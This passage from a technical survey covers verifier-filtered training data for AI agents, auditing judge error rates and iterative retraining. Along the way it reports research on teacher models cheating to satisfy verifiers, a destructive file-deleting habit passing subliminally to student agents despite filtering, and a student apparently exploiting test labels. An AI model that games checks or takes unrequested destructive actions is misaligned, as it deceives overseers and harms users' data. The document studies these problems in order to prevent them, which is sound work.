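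The experiment covers one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. The same problem could still arise in pipelines that give the teacher extra instructions and then delete them from the record. For example, a teacher told to make sure the verifier accepts its work may write a lot about the verifier. Keeping the instruction in the training data avoided the problem in this experiment. The researchers also suggest rewarding the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. For a filter, that would mean judging the reasoning text even when the result is correct.

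### Traits that no reader can see

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student without appearing in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Developers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on them without the cat instruction. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student outputs "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

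The main condition is that the teacher and the student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo students on a Qwen teacher's numbers and Qwen students on an OLMo teacher's. Across three animals in each direction, no student's preference for the teacher's animal rose by more than 1.3 percentage points.

Part of the signal is in how often each number occurs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured these frequencies in a teacher's output and drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect. A judge that reads one list at a time can't notice that a number such as 347 is slightly too common across 10,000 lists.

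Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues varied the size of the update in LoRA, a training method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after, but in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training.

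Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless animal preference. They trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. On 100 tasks where deletion was possible but not required, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the model before training.

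Some of this increase came from the length of the teacher's plans rather than its habit. The plans were very short, and a student that imitates them acts at once instead of investigating. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion. Its student chose destruction first 6.9% of the time. In a further test, agents could investigate first and their actions took effect. The student of the destructive teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the other student and 6.4% for the untrained model. Results varied widely even among students trained in the same way, three of which chose destruction 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the time in the first test.

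Adding a language model to the filter did not help. It removed only one more run, since each remaining plan was harmless on its own, and the new students averaged 41.8%. The filter may have contributed to the problem, because it discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and which tasks survived may carry information about the teacher. This can't be the whole explanation, since the habit also passed between larger models whose filter kept most of the data.

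The evidence for the obvious remedy, using a teacher from another model family, is less clear for agents than for number lists. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans, its rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. That increase might be due only to the plans being short. But in a smaller test with shell commands, a Qwen student's preference for the teacher's favourite command rose from 0% to 45%.

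Dang and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour of both teacher and student instead of relying on inspection of the data. The test has to leave the choice to the agent. Their students almost always obeyed instructions that prohibited destruction, so a test with such instructions would have missed the habit. Developers could also mask the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that masking removes most of the effect, but developers have to know which trait to look for.

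A judge can also pass on a trait, even if the student never reads the judge's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal then scored. In 17 of 48 variants of the experiment, the student's preference moved measurably towards that animal. The shifts were small and rarely changed the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student, which is another reason not to use a judge from the same family. The effect may be weaker with a filter that only accepts or rejects runs, because it gives the student less information than a detailed score.

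All of these faults can arise by accident. Outsiders can also tamper with data gathered from the open web, so developers need to know where each task and run came from.

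## Auditing the filter: how much wrong data gets through

Even if developers know a verifier's error rates, they can't tell from these alone how much of the finished dataset is wrong. That also depends on how often the teacher succeeds. Let b be the base rate, the share of all runs that really succeeded, and let FPR and FNR be the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. The precision of the filter is then

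precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b) · FPR]

The numerator is the share of all runs that succeeded and passed the filter. The denominator adds the failed runs that also passed.

Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts and 260 succeed, a rate close to the share of tasks counted as completed in GUI-360°. The table applies the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their two sets of web runs.

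| Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o), 140-run set | 198 | 333 | 37% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini), 140-run set | 174 | 163 | 52% |
| Universal Verifier, 140-run set | 177 | 7 | 96% |
| Universal Verifier, 106-run set | 179 | 59 | 75% |

Nearly two thirds of the 531 runs that WebVoyager's judge accepts are failures. A developer who looked only at the yield would still prefer this judge to the Universal Verifier, because it accepts more than twice as many runs.

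The last two rows describe the same verifier, and both are uncertain. The published rates imply that the 140-run set contains about 59 failures. Even a verifier that accepted none of 59 failures could have an actual false positive rate of 5%, which would lower its precision here to 83%. The rate measured on the second set was 8%, but the actual rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, which would put precision between 86% and 61%.

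Precision also depends on how hard the tasks are. With the error rates from the second set, precision is 93% if the teacher succeeds 60% of the time but only 49% if it succeeds 10% of the time. The share of accepted runs that are wrong is therefore highest on hard tasks, which datasets usually lack.

### What 86% agreement can mean

Many papers report only how often the judge's verdict matched a person's. For EvaAgent, the judge in GUI-360°, Mu and colleagues report 86% agreement on 100 randomly chosen runs. Suppose EvaAgent accepted 26 of those 100 runs, in line with its acceptance rate for tasks. The 14 wrong verdicts could then be divided in different ways:

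| Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Runs that really succeeded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 40 | 100% |
| 7 | 7 | 26 | 73% |
| 14 | 0 | 12 | 46% |

GUI-360° contains 17,189 accepted runs. The first row would mean that none of them failed, the second that about 4,600 did, and the third that about 9,300 did.

A judge that always answered "failed" would find no successful runs, but it would still agree with people on 74 of the 100 runs in the second row. In the third row it would agree on 88, more than EvaAgent.

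This calculation assumes that the audited runs resembled the whole pool, which isn't clear. The 26% acceptance rate is a share of tasks. EvaAgent accepted about 22% or 14% of runs, depending on which of the inconsistent published counts is right. At 22%, the minimum precision would fall to 35%, and at 14%, the 14 errors could account for every accepted run in the audit. Mu and colleagues could have removed most of this uncertainty by publishing how many of the 14 errors were wrong acceptances.

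### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's κ adjusts agreement for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person judged runs independently, each passing their usual share. In the 106-run set, people passed about 17 runs and the Universal Verifier about 19. By chance, both would pass a run 17/106 × 19/106 ≈ 3% of the time and both would fail it 89/106 × 87/106 ≈ 69% of the time, so pₑ is about 0.72. The observed agreement was 0.88, which gives κ = 0.16/0.28 ≈ 0.57, close to the published 0.58. A judge that always answers "failed" has a κ of 0.

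The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 81% of the first set and 88% of the second, but its false positive rate rose from 1% to 8% and κ fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Overall agreement rose because the second set consists mostly of failures, which this verifier recognises more reliably than successes.

But *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that κ also depends on the base rate. A judge with a false positive rate of 8% and a false negative rate of 31% has a κ of 0.61 when half of the runs succeed and 0.39 when 5% do. κ values from different sets of tasks therefore aren't directly comparable.

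Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge classifies correctly. It doesn't change with the base rate, and it suits their purpose of comparing how often different models do something. But the judge with the higher balanced accuracy can be the worse filter. In one of their examples, 200 of 1,000 items belong to the class that two judges are looking for. One judge selects 50 of them plus 20 wrong items, and the other selects 40 and no wrong items. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60. For training data the second would usually be better, since developers can make up the ten-item difference by running more attempts but won't know which 20 of the first judge's 70 items are wrong.

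### Auditing only the accepted runs

Wei and colleagues audited ANCHOR, their pipeline for branching new desktop runs off existing ones, by drawing 100 runs at random after verification. Annotators who couldn't see the verifier's verdicts reached the same verdict as the verifier on 87. Wei and colleagues describe these runs as "automatically verified" and say the audit was meant to check what the filter had admitted, so the sample seems to have contained only accepted runs. If so, the other 13 were wrongly accepted, and the filter's precision is 87%, whatever the base rate.

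The 95% confidence interval for the 87% is 79.0% to 92.2%, so about 140 to 370 of ANCHOR's 1,777 runs would be failures. If the sample also included rejected runs, the 87% would be as ambiguous as EvaAgent's 86%.

Wei and colleagues describe most of the 13 disagreements as minor or borderline, so serious failures may be rarer than that number suggests. But the annotators compared each run with an instruction that a model may have rewritten to fit the run, so they couldn't detect when a run departed from the original task. An audit of accepted runs also can't show how many good runs the filter discarded.

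### Retries add errors

Retries raise the chance of a wrong acceptance in the same way as they raise the chance of a success. If a task is impossible and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in k attempts is

1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ

With a false positive rate of 8%, this is 28% after four attempts and 49% after eight.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks. The teacher completes 500 of them half the time and never completes the other 500. The verifier has a false positive rate of 8% and a false negative rate of 31%. Each task leaves the queue once the verifier accepts a run.

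| Attempts allowed | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision | Precision of the last round alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 60 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 279 | 109 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 | 384 | 186 | 67% | 53% |
| 8 | 439 | 294 | 60% | 20% |

Possible tasks leave the queue early, so the tasks in later rounds are mostly impossible. Rounds five to eight add 55 successes and 108 failures.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same thing with programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew 200 solutions per problem from each of several models, accepted the first one that passed the problem's standard tests, and then checked it with a far more thorough set. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. When they scored each correct solution as +1 and each wrong one as −4, the best number of attempts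 was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computing time. The models are old, but the effect comes from the mix of easy and hard problems, so it should also occur with newer models. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same problem in training data collected by rejection sampling, though they didn't train a model to test this.

If the verifier's errors aren't independent, retries may let through less wrong data. A judge that misreads a particular page may misread it every time. In the extreme case, the judge gives the same verdict on every failed attempt at a task, so 8% of the impossible tasks get through on the first attempt and no more get through later. A developer can check whether the errors are independent by recording the attempt number of each accepted run and auditing the late acceptances separately.

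### How to carry out an audit

A few hundred human judgements are enough for a useful estimate of both error rates. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw random samples of accepted and rejected runs separately.
2. Choose the sample sizes from the margin of error that is acceptable.
3. Have people judge the runs without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
4. Mix in runs whose outcome is already known.
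5. Inspect cases where two verifiers disagree.
6. Repeat the audit when the teacher, the judge or the mix of tasks changes.

A single random sample would contain too few accepted runs. If the filter accepts 24% of runs, a random 280 will include only about 67 of them. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number of accepted runs to review is

n = 1.96² · P(1 − P) / e²

where P is the expected precision. At a precision of 90%, a margin of five points either way takes about 140 runs, and a margin of two points takes about 860.

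Suppose a pool contains 10,000 runs and reviewers check 140 of each kind:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the pool | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Runs reviewed | 140 | 140 |
| Reviewed runs that really succeeded | 105 (75%) | 15 (10.7%) |
| Estimated successes in the pool | 1,800 | 814 |
| Estimated failures in the pool | 600 | 6,786 |

The precision is 75%, with a margin of about seven points because the precision was lower than expected. The base rate is 2,614/10,000, or 26%. The false positive rate is 600/7,386, or 8%, and the false negative rate is 814/2,614, or 31%. The false negative rate is the least certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 40%, because the estimate of 814 runs in the pool is based on 15 reviewed runs. At five minutes per run, the 280 reviews take about 23 hours, or twice that if two people judge every run.

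Reviewers need practice before they start. Rosset and colleagues first had their outside annotators judge ten runs with known labels. But even when giving their first, blind verdicts, the annotators could see the Universal Verifier's criteria, though not its scores, so they may have adopted its interpretation of the task. It would be safer to show reviewers only the task and the run until they have recorded their verdicts. A third person could then settle disagreements between the reviewers and the judge after reading the judge's reasons, which sometimes expose mistakes by the reviewers.

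Runs with known outcomes test both the reviewers and the judge. A developer could deliberately file one March trip under "Train" in the expenses workbook, so that any run that reports 445 is a known failure. Impossible tasks work too, such as converting a chart that doesn't exist. Any of these runs that the judge accepts as completed is a false positive, and nobody has to review it. At a false positive rate of 8%, the judge would accept about 16 of 200 such runs. But planted faults may be easier to spot than the teacher's own mistakes, so the judge's real error rate could be higher.

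Developers can find faults quickly by looking at where verifiers disagree. In *EvoCUA*, a model writes each task together with a program that checks the final state. An agent then attempts the task in a sandbox, and the developers calculate two pass rates, one from the checking program and one from a reward model. People spot-check tasks where these rates differ widely. If the checking program is wrong, the developers correct the process that writes these programs, which can prevent the same fault in later tasks.

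Auditing only the runs on which two verifiers disagree misses the errors that both make. These shared errors are common even among judges from different companies. The disputed runs are also not a random sample, so developers can't use them to estimate precision for the whole dataset.

### Estimating error in later batches

If a developer collects new runs every day with the same teacher and judge, labelling a fresh sample each time may cost too much. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for screening tests, estimates the base rate of a new batch from the error rates in an earlier audit:

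b = (A − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Here A is the share of the new batch that the judge accepted. Using the rates from the example audit, the estimated base rate for a batch with 24% accepted is (0.24 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08 − 0.31) = 0.16/0.61, or 26%. The developer can put this base rate into the precision formula. The table shows the result for three batches.

| Runs accepted | Estimated base rate | Estimated precision |
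|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7% | 38% |
| 24% | 26% | 75% |
| 40% | 52% | 90% |

If the acceptance rate falls from 24% to 12% and the judge's error rates haven't changed, most of the runs it now accepts are failures, even though it may appear to have become stricter. An acceptance rate below 8% would give a negative base rate, so either the old error rates no longer apply or chance has distorted one of the figures.

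Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt this correction to model judges and derive a margin of error that includes the uncertainty of the audit. If the audit contained 100 successes and 100 failures and the new batch is large, their formula gives a margin of about 7.5 percentage points either way for the 26% in the second row. The interval for the first row extends down to zero, so that batch might contain hardly any successes. When few runs pass, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more failures than successes, because the false positive rate then contributes most of the uncertainty.

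The correction isn't always worth using. Lee and colleagues also compare it with using the same number of human labels on a random sample of the new batch. If a judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can give the more precise estimate only if both are below about 15%. The judge in the example fails their test at a base rate of 26%, so labeling a sample of the new batch would be better if the developer can afford it. The correction also only estimates how many accepted runs are wrong, not which ones, so it doesn't make the dataset any cleaner.

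A more serious problem is that the old error rates may not apply to a new teacher. The correction still works if the tasks become harder or easier, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with exam answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large's judgments made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made Gemma 3 appear even further behind, by 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

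The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. The quantity 1 − FPR − FNR, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Since the correction divides by this quantity, a low value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma 3 being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on human labels when the judge is weak, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the real difference.

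Fiedler recommends publishing a judge's error rates, with confidence intervals, for each model it assesses. A data pipeline therefore needs a new audit when the teacher changes. In Li's tests on programming tasks, judges accepted more failed code from stronger agents. If a new teacher's runs pass more often, the teacher may be succeeding more or the judge may be missing more of its failures, and only new human labels can show which.

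## What training on filtered runs does to the student

An audit can estimate how many failed runs remain in a dataset, but not how much they harm the student. To measure that harm, developers can train one student on every run and another on only the runs the filter accepted, then give both the same test.

### Training with and without a filter

Wu and colleagues did this in *Terminal-Universe*, their pipeline for command-line tasks. Some tasks use one workspace. In the harder ones, the agent studies a read-only workspace, then adds a missing feature to another. The scores are the percentages of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks solved, averaged over six test runs and followed by the spread.

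| Tasks | All runs | Score | Accepted runs only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One workspace | 35,100 | 56.0 ± 3.3 | 25,400 | 56.4 ± 2.6 |
| Two workspaces | 7,100 | 53.2 ± 2.1 | 3,500 | 55.4 ± 2.7 |

Filtering made no measurable difference on the simpler tasks. On the harder ones, the student trained on half the data scored 2.2 points higher, and Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more there. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is √((2.1² + 2.7²)/6), or about 1.4 points, so the 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

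The comparison may also understate the value of an accepted run, because the filtered sets are smaller. The experiment in which Wu and colleagues doubled the number of workspaces suggests that a student trained on 25,400 unfiltered runs would have scored about 55. At the least, filtering saved training time without lowering the score.

An agent wrote tests for each task, and a program kept a run only if its final files passed all of them. But the teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the tasks and the tests and also attempted the tasks, so the same misreadings could affect both the tests and the runs. Some tests may also have rejected correct runs, which would make the filter look less useful.

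In *ML-AutoResearch*, where agents improve machine-learning programs and an evaluation script scores the results, Cai and colleagues compared two filters with no filter. They report that the better filter keeps only runs that beat the starting program. It gave better results than no filter on 9 of 13 test tasks, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time if filtering made no difference. The other filter, which compares each run with the average for its task, did better on 7 tasks, worse on 5 and the same on 1.

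The student trained on runs that beat the starting program scored a suspicious 100% on the image collections CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where even the best classifiers make some errors. It may have found a way to use the test labels. A filter based on scores alone would also keep any teacher runs that used such a shortcut.

### A loose filter that worked as well as a strict one

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, varied how strict the filter was for coding agents. Their teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, receives a vague hint that a function has a bug and changes the code. It then writes a description of the change and, in a second run, tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The check compares the two sets of changed lines, P₁ and P₂:

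r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

If the second run contains every line that the first one changed, r is 1. Students trained on up to 7,400 runs, selected with thresholds for r from 0 (no filter) to 1, scored within 2.9 points of each other on a standard programming benchmark. Shen and colleagues conclude that verification isn't necessary at this scale. They suggest that even an incorrect run can teach a student how to turn an intention into a relevant edit.

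The statistical test behind this result gave p = 0.066 with three seeds per threshold, which doesn't establish that the thresholds are equally good. Because nobody tested the first change, r doesn't measure correctness, and a run with r = 1 may be a perfect copy of a mistake. Shen and colleagues found that r closely tracks test results across 1,036 benchmark evaluations, but the reference changes in that benchmark come from real fixes.

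With the same teacher and 4,776 runs each, students trained on exact reproductions scored 30.0%, while students trained on SWE-smith, whose runs have to pass the repository's tests, scored 25.3%. The two datasets also contain different tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of how the runs were checked.

Deleting the reasoning text from the training runs reduced the score from 41% to 23%, a far larger effect than that of any threshold, although the students without reasoning text had only one seed. Students apparently learn a great deal from the reasoning text, which neither a test suite nor a comparison of changed lines examines.

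None of these three experiments used a language model judge as the filter. Two experiments described earlier did, one with iPhone tasks and the other in *From Procedures to Permissions*. Both favour filtering, but they don't show that a judge works better than tests, because the tasks, students and shares of failed runs all differ across the experiments.

### Keeping part of a failed run

A filter can keep part of a run. In some of their tasks, Wu and colleagues have a model play a user who makes up to six follow-up requests. A program tests the work after each round. If the work fails, the simulated user complains in everyday language, without revealing the tests. The pipeline removes any failed rounds at the end of a session and keeps the rest if at least two rounds passed. In 69.6% of the 3,079 sessions it kept, the agent repaired an earlier failure. Rejecting every session with a failed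 round would have removed these examples of recovery.

Adding the sessions to the one-workspace data raised the student's score from 18.4 to 21.0 on a benchmark of long series of coding requests. The score reached only 18.8 with sessions generated without test feedback. Both differences are uncertain because the benchmark has just 26 tasks.

A student trained on such a session also learns to imitate the agent's original mistake. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report by Alibaba's MAI Team on an agent that plans and carries out tasks on phones, describes a pipeline that avoids this by marking the turns in which the agent made an error and leaving them out of the training loss. The mistake stays in the history, so the student still learns the recovery that follows. This works only if the pipeline marks the right turns, and models are poor at locating errors in long runs.

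### How many wrong examples a student can tolerate

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answer this question for a very simple student. It learns to sort points into two classes, using labels from another model. A share p of the labels is wrong. The filter keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the student becomes perfect if

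p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above this limit. The condition is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that more than half of the accepted examples must be correct. In the terms used for agent runs, φ is 1 − FNR and ψ is FPR. With the Universal Verifier's error rates on the 106-run set, the limit is about 90% failed runs before filtering.

The proof assumes two symmetrical clouds of points, a linear classifier, and a filter that treats each example independently. Most importantly, it assumes that every wrong label is the exact opposite of the right one, so the classifier learns whichever kind is in the majority. Real agent runs can fail in many unrelated ways, which may do less harm than the theorem predicts. But a consistent fault can spread from a tiny minority of runs, as it did from the fewer than 200 cheating runs in *Countdown-Code*.

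Feng and colleagues also trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, using answers from an earlier model. Only 20% of the earlier model's answers were within 1% of the truth. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the earlier model, but it matched the earlier model when trained on answers from a filter that kept every good answer and slightly more than half of the bad ones. About two thirds of the answers the filter kept were still bad, but many of those were close to correct.

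Feng and colleagues' experiment with news summaries suggests that a stronger model isn't always a better filter. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and the filter kept those to which a chosen model assigned the highest probability. Filtering with Llama-3, a better summariser, worked about as well as choosing at random, but filtering with Llama-2 itself produced a student better than the model that wrote the summaries. The researchers think Llama-2's selection favoured summaries that are easy to learn. Neither model was prompted to judge quality, so the result may not apply to a judge that is.

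### Hard tasks thin out

Even a perfect filter changes the mix of tasks, because accepted runs come only from tasks the teacher can do. In *Terminal-Universe*, the two-workspace tasks made up 17% of attempts but only 12% of accepted runs. In *ML-AutoResearch*, keeping only runs that beat the starting program removes all 195 tasks on which GPT-5 never beat it.

Accepted runs also tend to be short. In GUI-360°, they were less than half as long as failed ones. Limits on the length of training examples can remove even more of the long runs. About 35% of the raw runs in *ML-AutoResearch* exceeded 32,768 tokens, and Cai and colleagues dropped them because students trained on complete runs did better than students trained on a set that included shortened ones.

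Shen and colleagues found that it depends on how much is missing. They trained students on 3,000 runs of each kind:

| Training runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Fit completely within the limit | 40.6% |
| Slightly too long, with the end cut off | 43.0% |
| Random runs over the limit, with the end cut off | 37.5% |

The researchers suspect that the slightly longer runs come from harder tasks, and that cutting them short removes little except the routine steps of submitting the work. A developer could therefore keep some hard tasks in the dataset by accepting runs with small cuts.

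### When the student becomes the next teacher

Some developers repeat the whole process, using each student as the teacher for the next round. Suppose the student reproduces the accepted runs in exactly the proportions in which they occur. For a given task, the probability of a run x in the next round is then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · a(x) / Σᵧ pₜ(y) · a(y)

where a(x) is the probability that the judge accepts x. Each round multiplies a run's probability by its chance of acceptance, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

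In the expenses workbook, an agent could total the travel payments with a formula or add them up in its reasoning and type the result. Suppose both methods give the right total and the agent starts out using each half the time. The judge accepts 80% of the runs with a formula and 60% of those with a typed total. After one round of training on the accepted runs, the share of formulas is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or 57%. The ratio of formulas to typed totals grows by a factor of 4/3 each round, so after five rounds it is (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2 to 1, and 81% of runs use a formula. After ten rounds, 95% do.

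The judge in this example never accepts a failed run, and its only errors are rejecting successful ones. These false negatives only waste good runs in a single round, but over several rounds they nearly eliminate one correct way of working, because the judge rejects that style more often than the other.

False positives can accumulate too. Suppose a teacher succeeds 26% of the time and a judge accepts 69% of the successes and 8% of the failures, as in the example audit. The judge accepts only 5% of ordinary failures, but the average is 8% because it accepts 90% of a rare kind that looks convincing, such as a run that confidently reports a total with one trip left out.

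| Rounds of training | Correct runs | Convincing failures | Other failures | Share of runs the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 3% | 71% | 24% |
| 1 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 61% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 1% | 71% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0% | 75% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 0% | 81% |

The share of correct runs peaks after two rounds and then falls, because the judge accepts convincing failures more often than correct runs. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who measures progress with the same judge would see steady improvement. Real students don't copy proportions this exactly, so the timing is only illustrative.

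### What the theory adds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar process in which people choose their favourite from K generated images. The probability of choosing image x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. If K is very large and the new model can learn any distribution perfectly, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the same rule as for agent runs, with e^r(x) in place of the acceptance probability.

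Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with no other data, the average of e^r(x) rises as long as the rewards vary. Eventually the model produces only the highest-reward outputs among those the original model could produce. Variety remains only among outputs that tie for the top reward, so the model would keep both ways of totalling the expenses only if the judge accepted them equally often. For very large K, t rounds are equivalent to training once for the highest reward with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model, so each additional round weakens the penalty.

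Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing original data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution, though its average reward still rises above the starting level. In the example with two styles, if half of each round's data came from the original even mix, the share of formulas would settle at 57% instead of approaching 100%.

A later paper, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), considers a mistaken verifier. In the paper's model, a student estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, and the verifier accepts data points close to its own, slightly wrong estimate. Filtering helps at first because it removes noise, but in the long run the student's estimate converges to the verifier's, including its error. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. The early gains can still last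 a long time. In one experiment, the pictures from an image model initially trained on 500 handwritten digits became much clearer over 40 rounds of filtered retraining.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from deliberate tampering with the data selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies the case where users' preferences change along with the model, which adds a risk that both drift together. A judge and student could drift in a similar way if developers kept retraining the judge on the latest student's runs.

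For agents, developers usually supply the tasks, so the multiplication applies to the ways of doing each task. Hard tasks don't necessarily become rarer every round, since the student may solve more of them as it improves and bring them back into the data. If the model also writes the tasks and a judge filters them, the task mix can drift as well.

### A closed loop with human review

The development process in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* tries to correct the task mix after every round. Agents write tasks, and the planner attempts them in programmed sandboxes, in environments simulated by a language model and on real phones. Other agents then analyse the results and propose changes to the data:

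- For tasks the planner has mastered, they keep only a small set so that it doesn't lose the skill.
- They give more weight to tasks it completes only some of the time.
- They group failures by cause, such as choosing the wrong tool or stopping too early, and use the groups for targeted repair.
- If the existing data doesn't cover an ability, they write new tasks for it.

Human reviewers approve, revise or reject these changes before the developers finalize the dataset for the next round. They also receive individual runs that have conflicting or weak evidence or raise safety concerns. A run that completes its task must also pass a separate check of whether its record is suitable for learning before it enters the training set.

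Reweighting tasks can keep hard ones in the data, but it doesn't stop the drift toward one of two ways of doing the same task. If a judge accepts 80% of runs in one style and 60% in the other, the first style will still take over. Reviewers could notice this by checking a random sample of rejected runs in every round, but not by checking only the runs that the pipeline flagged as uncertain.

The MAI Team tested a related loop that alternates reinforcement learning with revisions to the agent's instructions. After four rounds, the model scored 88.5% on the team's own mobile benchmark, compared with 84.2% for the starting model with the same kind of supporting software. On MCPMark, a public benchmark of tool use, three rounds raised the score from 42.3% to 47.0%. The team didn't compare these results with a model that received the same training with unchanged instructions, so it's unclear how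 much the alternation helped. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of human review, and the team doesn't claim that the loop can keep improving on its own.

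## Using judged runs to test agents

Developers often hold back some of the accepted runs and test agents on them. A wrongly accepted run is only one bad example among thousands in training data, but in a test it becomes part of the answer key, so an agent that avoids the teacher's mistake loses points.

### A test made of the teachers' successes

GUI-360°-Bench contains 3,439 runs, a fifth of the accepted runs in GUI-360°. The tested model receives saved screens one at a time and answers one of three questions. It never operates Word, Excel or PowerPoint.

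| Question | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the element? | Screenshot and the teacher's thought | Any point inside the control the teacher used |
| Which controls are on the screen? | Screenshot | The list that Windows provides |
| What is the next action? | Request and screenshot, with or without the list of controls | The teacher's action |

For the first question, Windows supplies the position of every control, but the teacher decided which control is the target. If the teacher's thought was to make a phrase bold and it clicked Italic, the Italic button counts as the correct answer. EvaAgent, the judge that accepted the runs, can't make the answer to the second question wrong, because a failed run also consists of real screens.

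The third question depends most on the teacher. Mu and colleagues count a step as correct only if the function, its arguments and the signal to continue or finish all match the teacher's. If the teacher clicked the Bold button and the tested model answers with Ctrl+B, the step counts as wrong, even though the document would look the same.

Even the teacher models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, match only 36.7% and 39.2% of the recorded steps when they have the list of controls, and about 3% from screenshots alone. Some of these mismatches are probably real errors, since the test leaves out the planner's subtasks. Others may be valid actions that the teacher did not take in the recorded run.

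In the middle case of the earlier calculation for EvaAgent, 73% of the accepted runs really succeeded, which would make about 900 of the test runs failures. The test also leaves out every task that both teachers failed, nearly three quarters of those they attempted. An agent that can do those tasks gets no credit for it, so this test can't show that a student has overtaken its teachers.

### One correct action per step

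*GUI-Libra*, a project that trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, explains the problem using a screen with two valid actions and one invalid action. The percentages here are invented.

| | Teacher's action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Score by matching | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Agent B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

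Scoring agents by how often they match the demonstrated action ranks the worse agent first. *GUI-Libra* (2026) adds that a model can raise this score by concentrating on the demonstrated action and dropping other valid ones, which may leave it less able to cope when a live application behaves differently from the demonstration.

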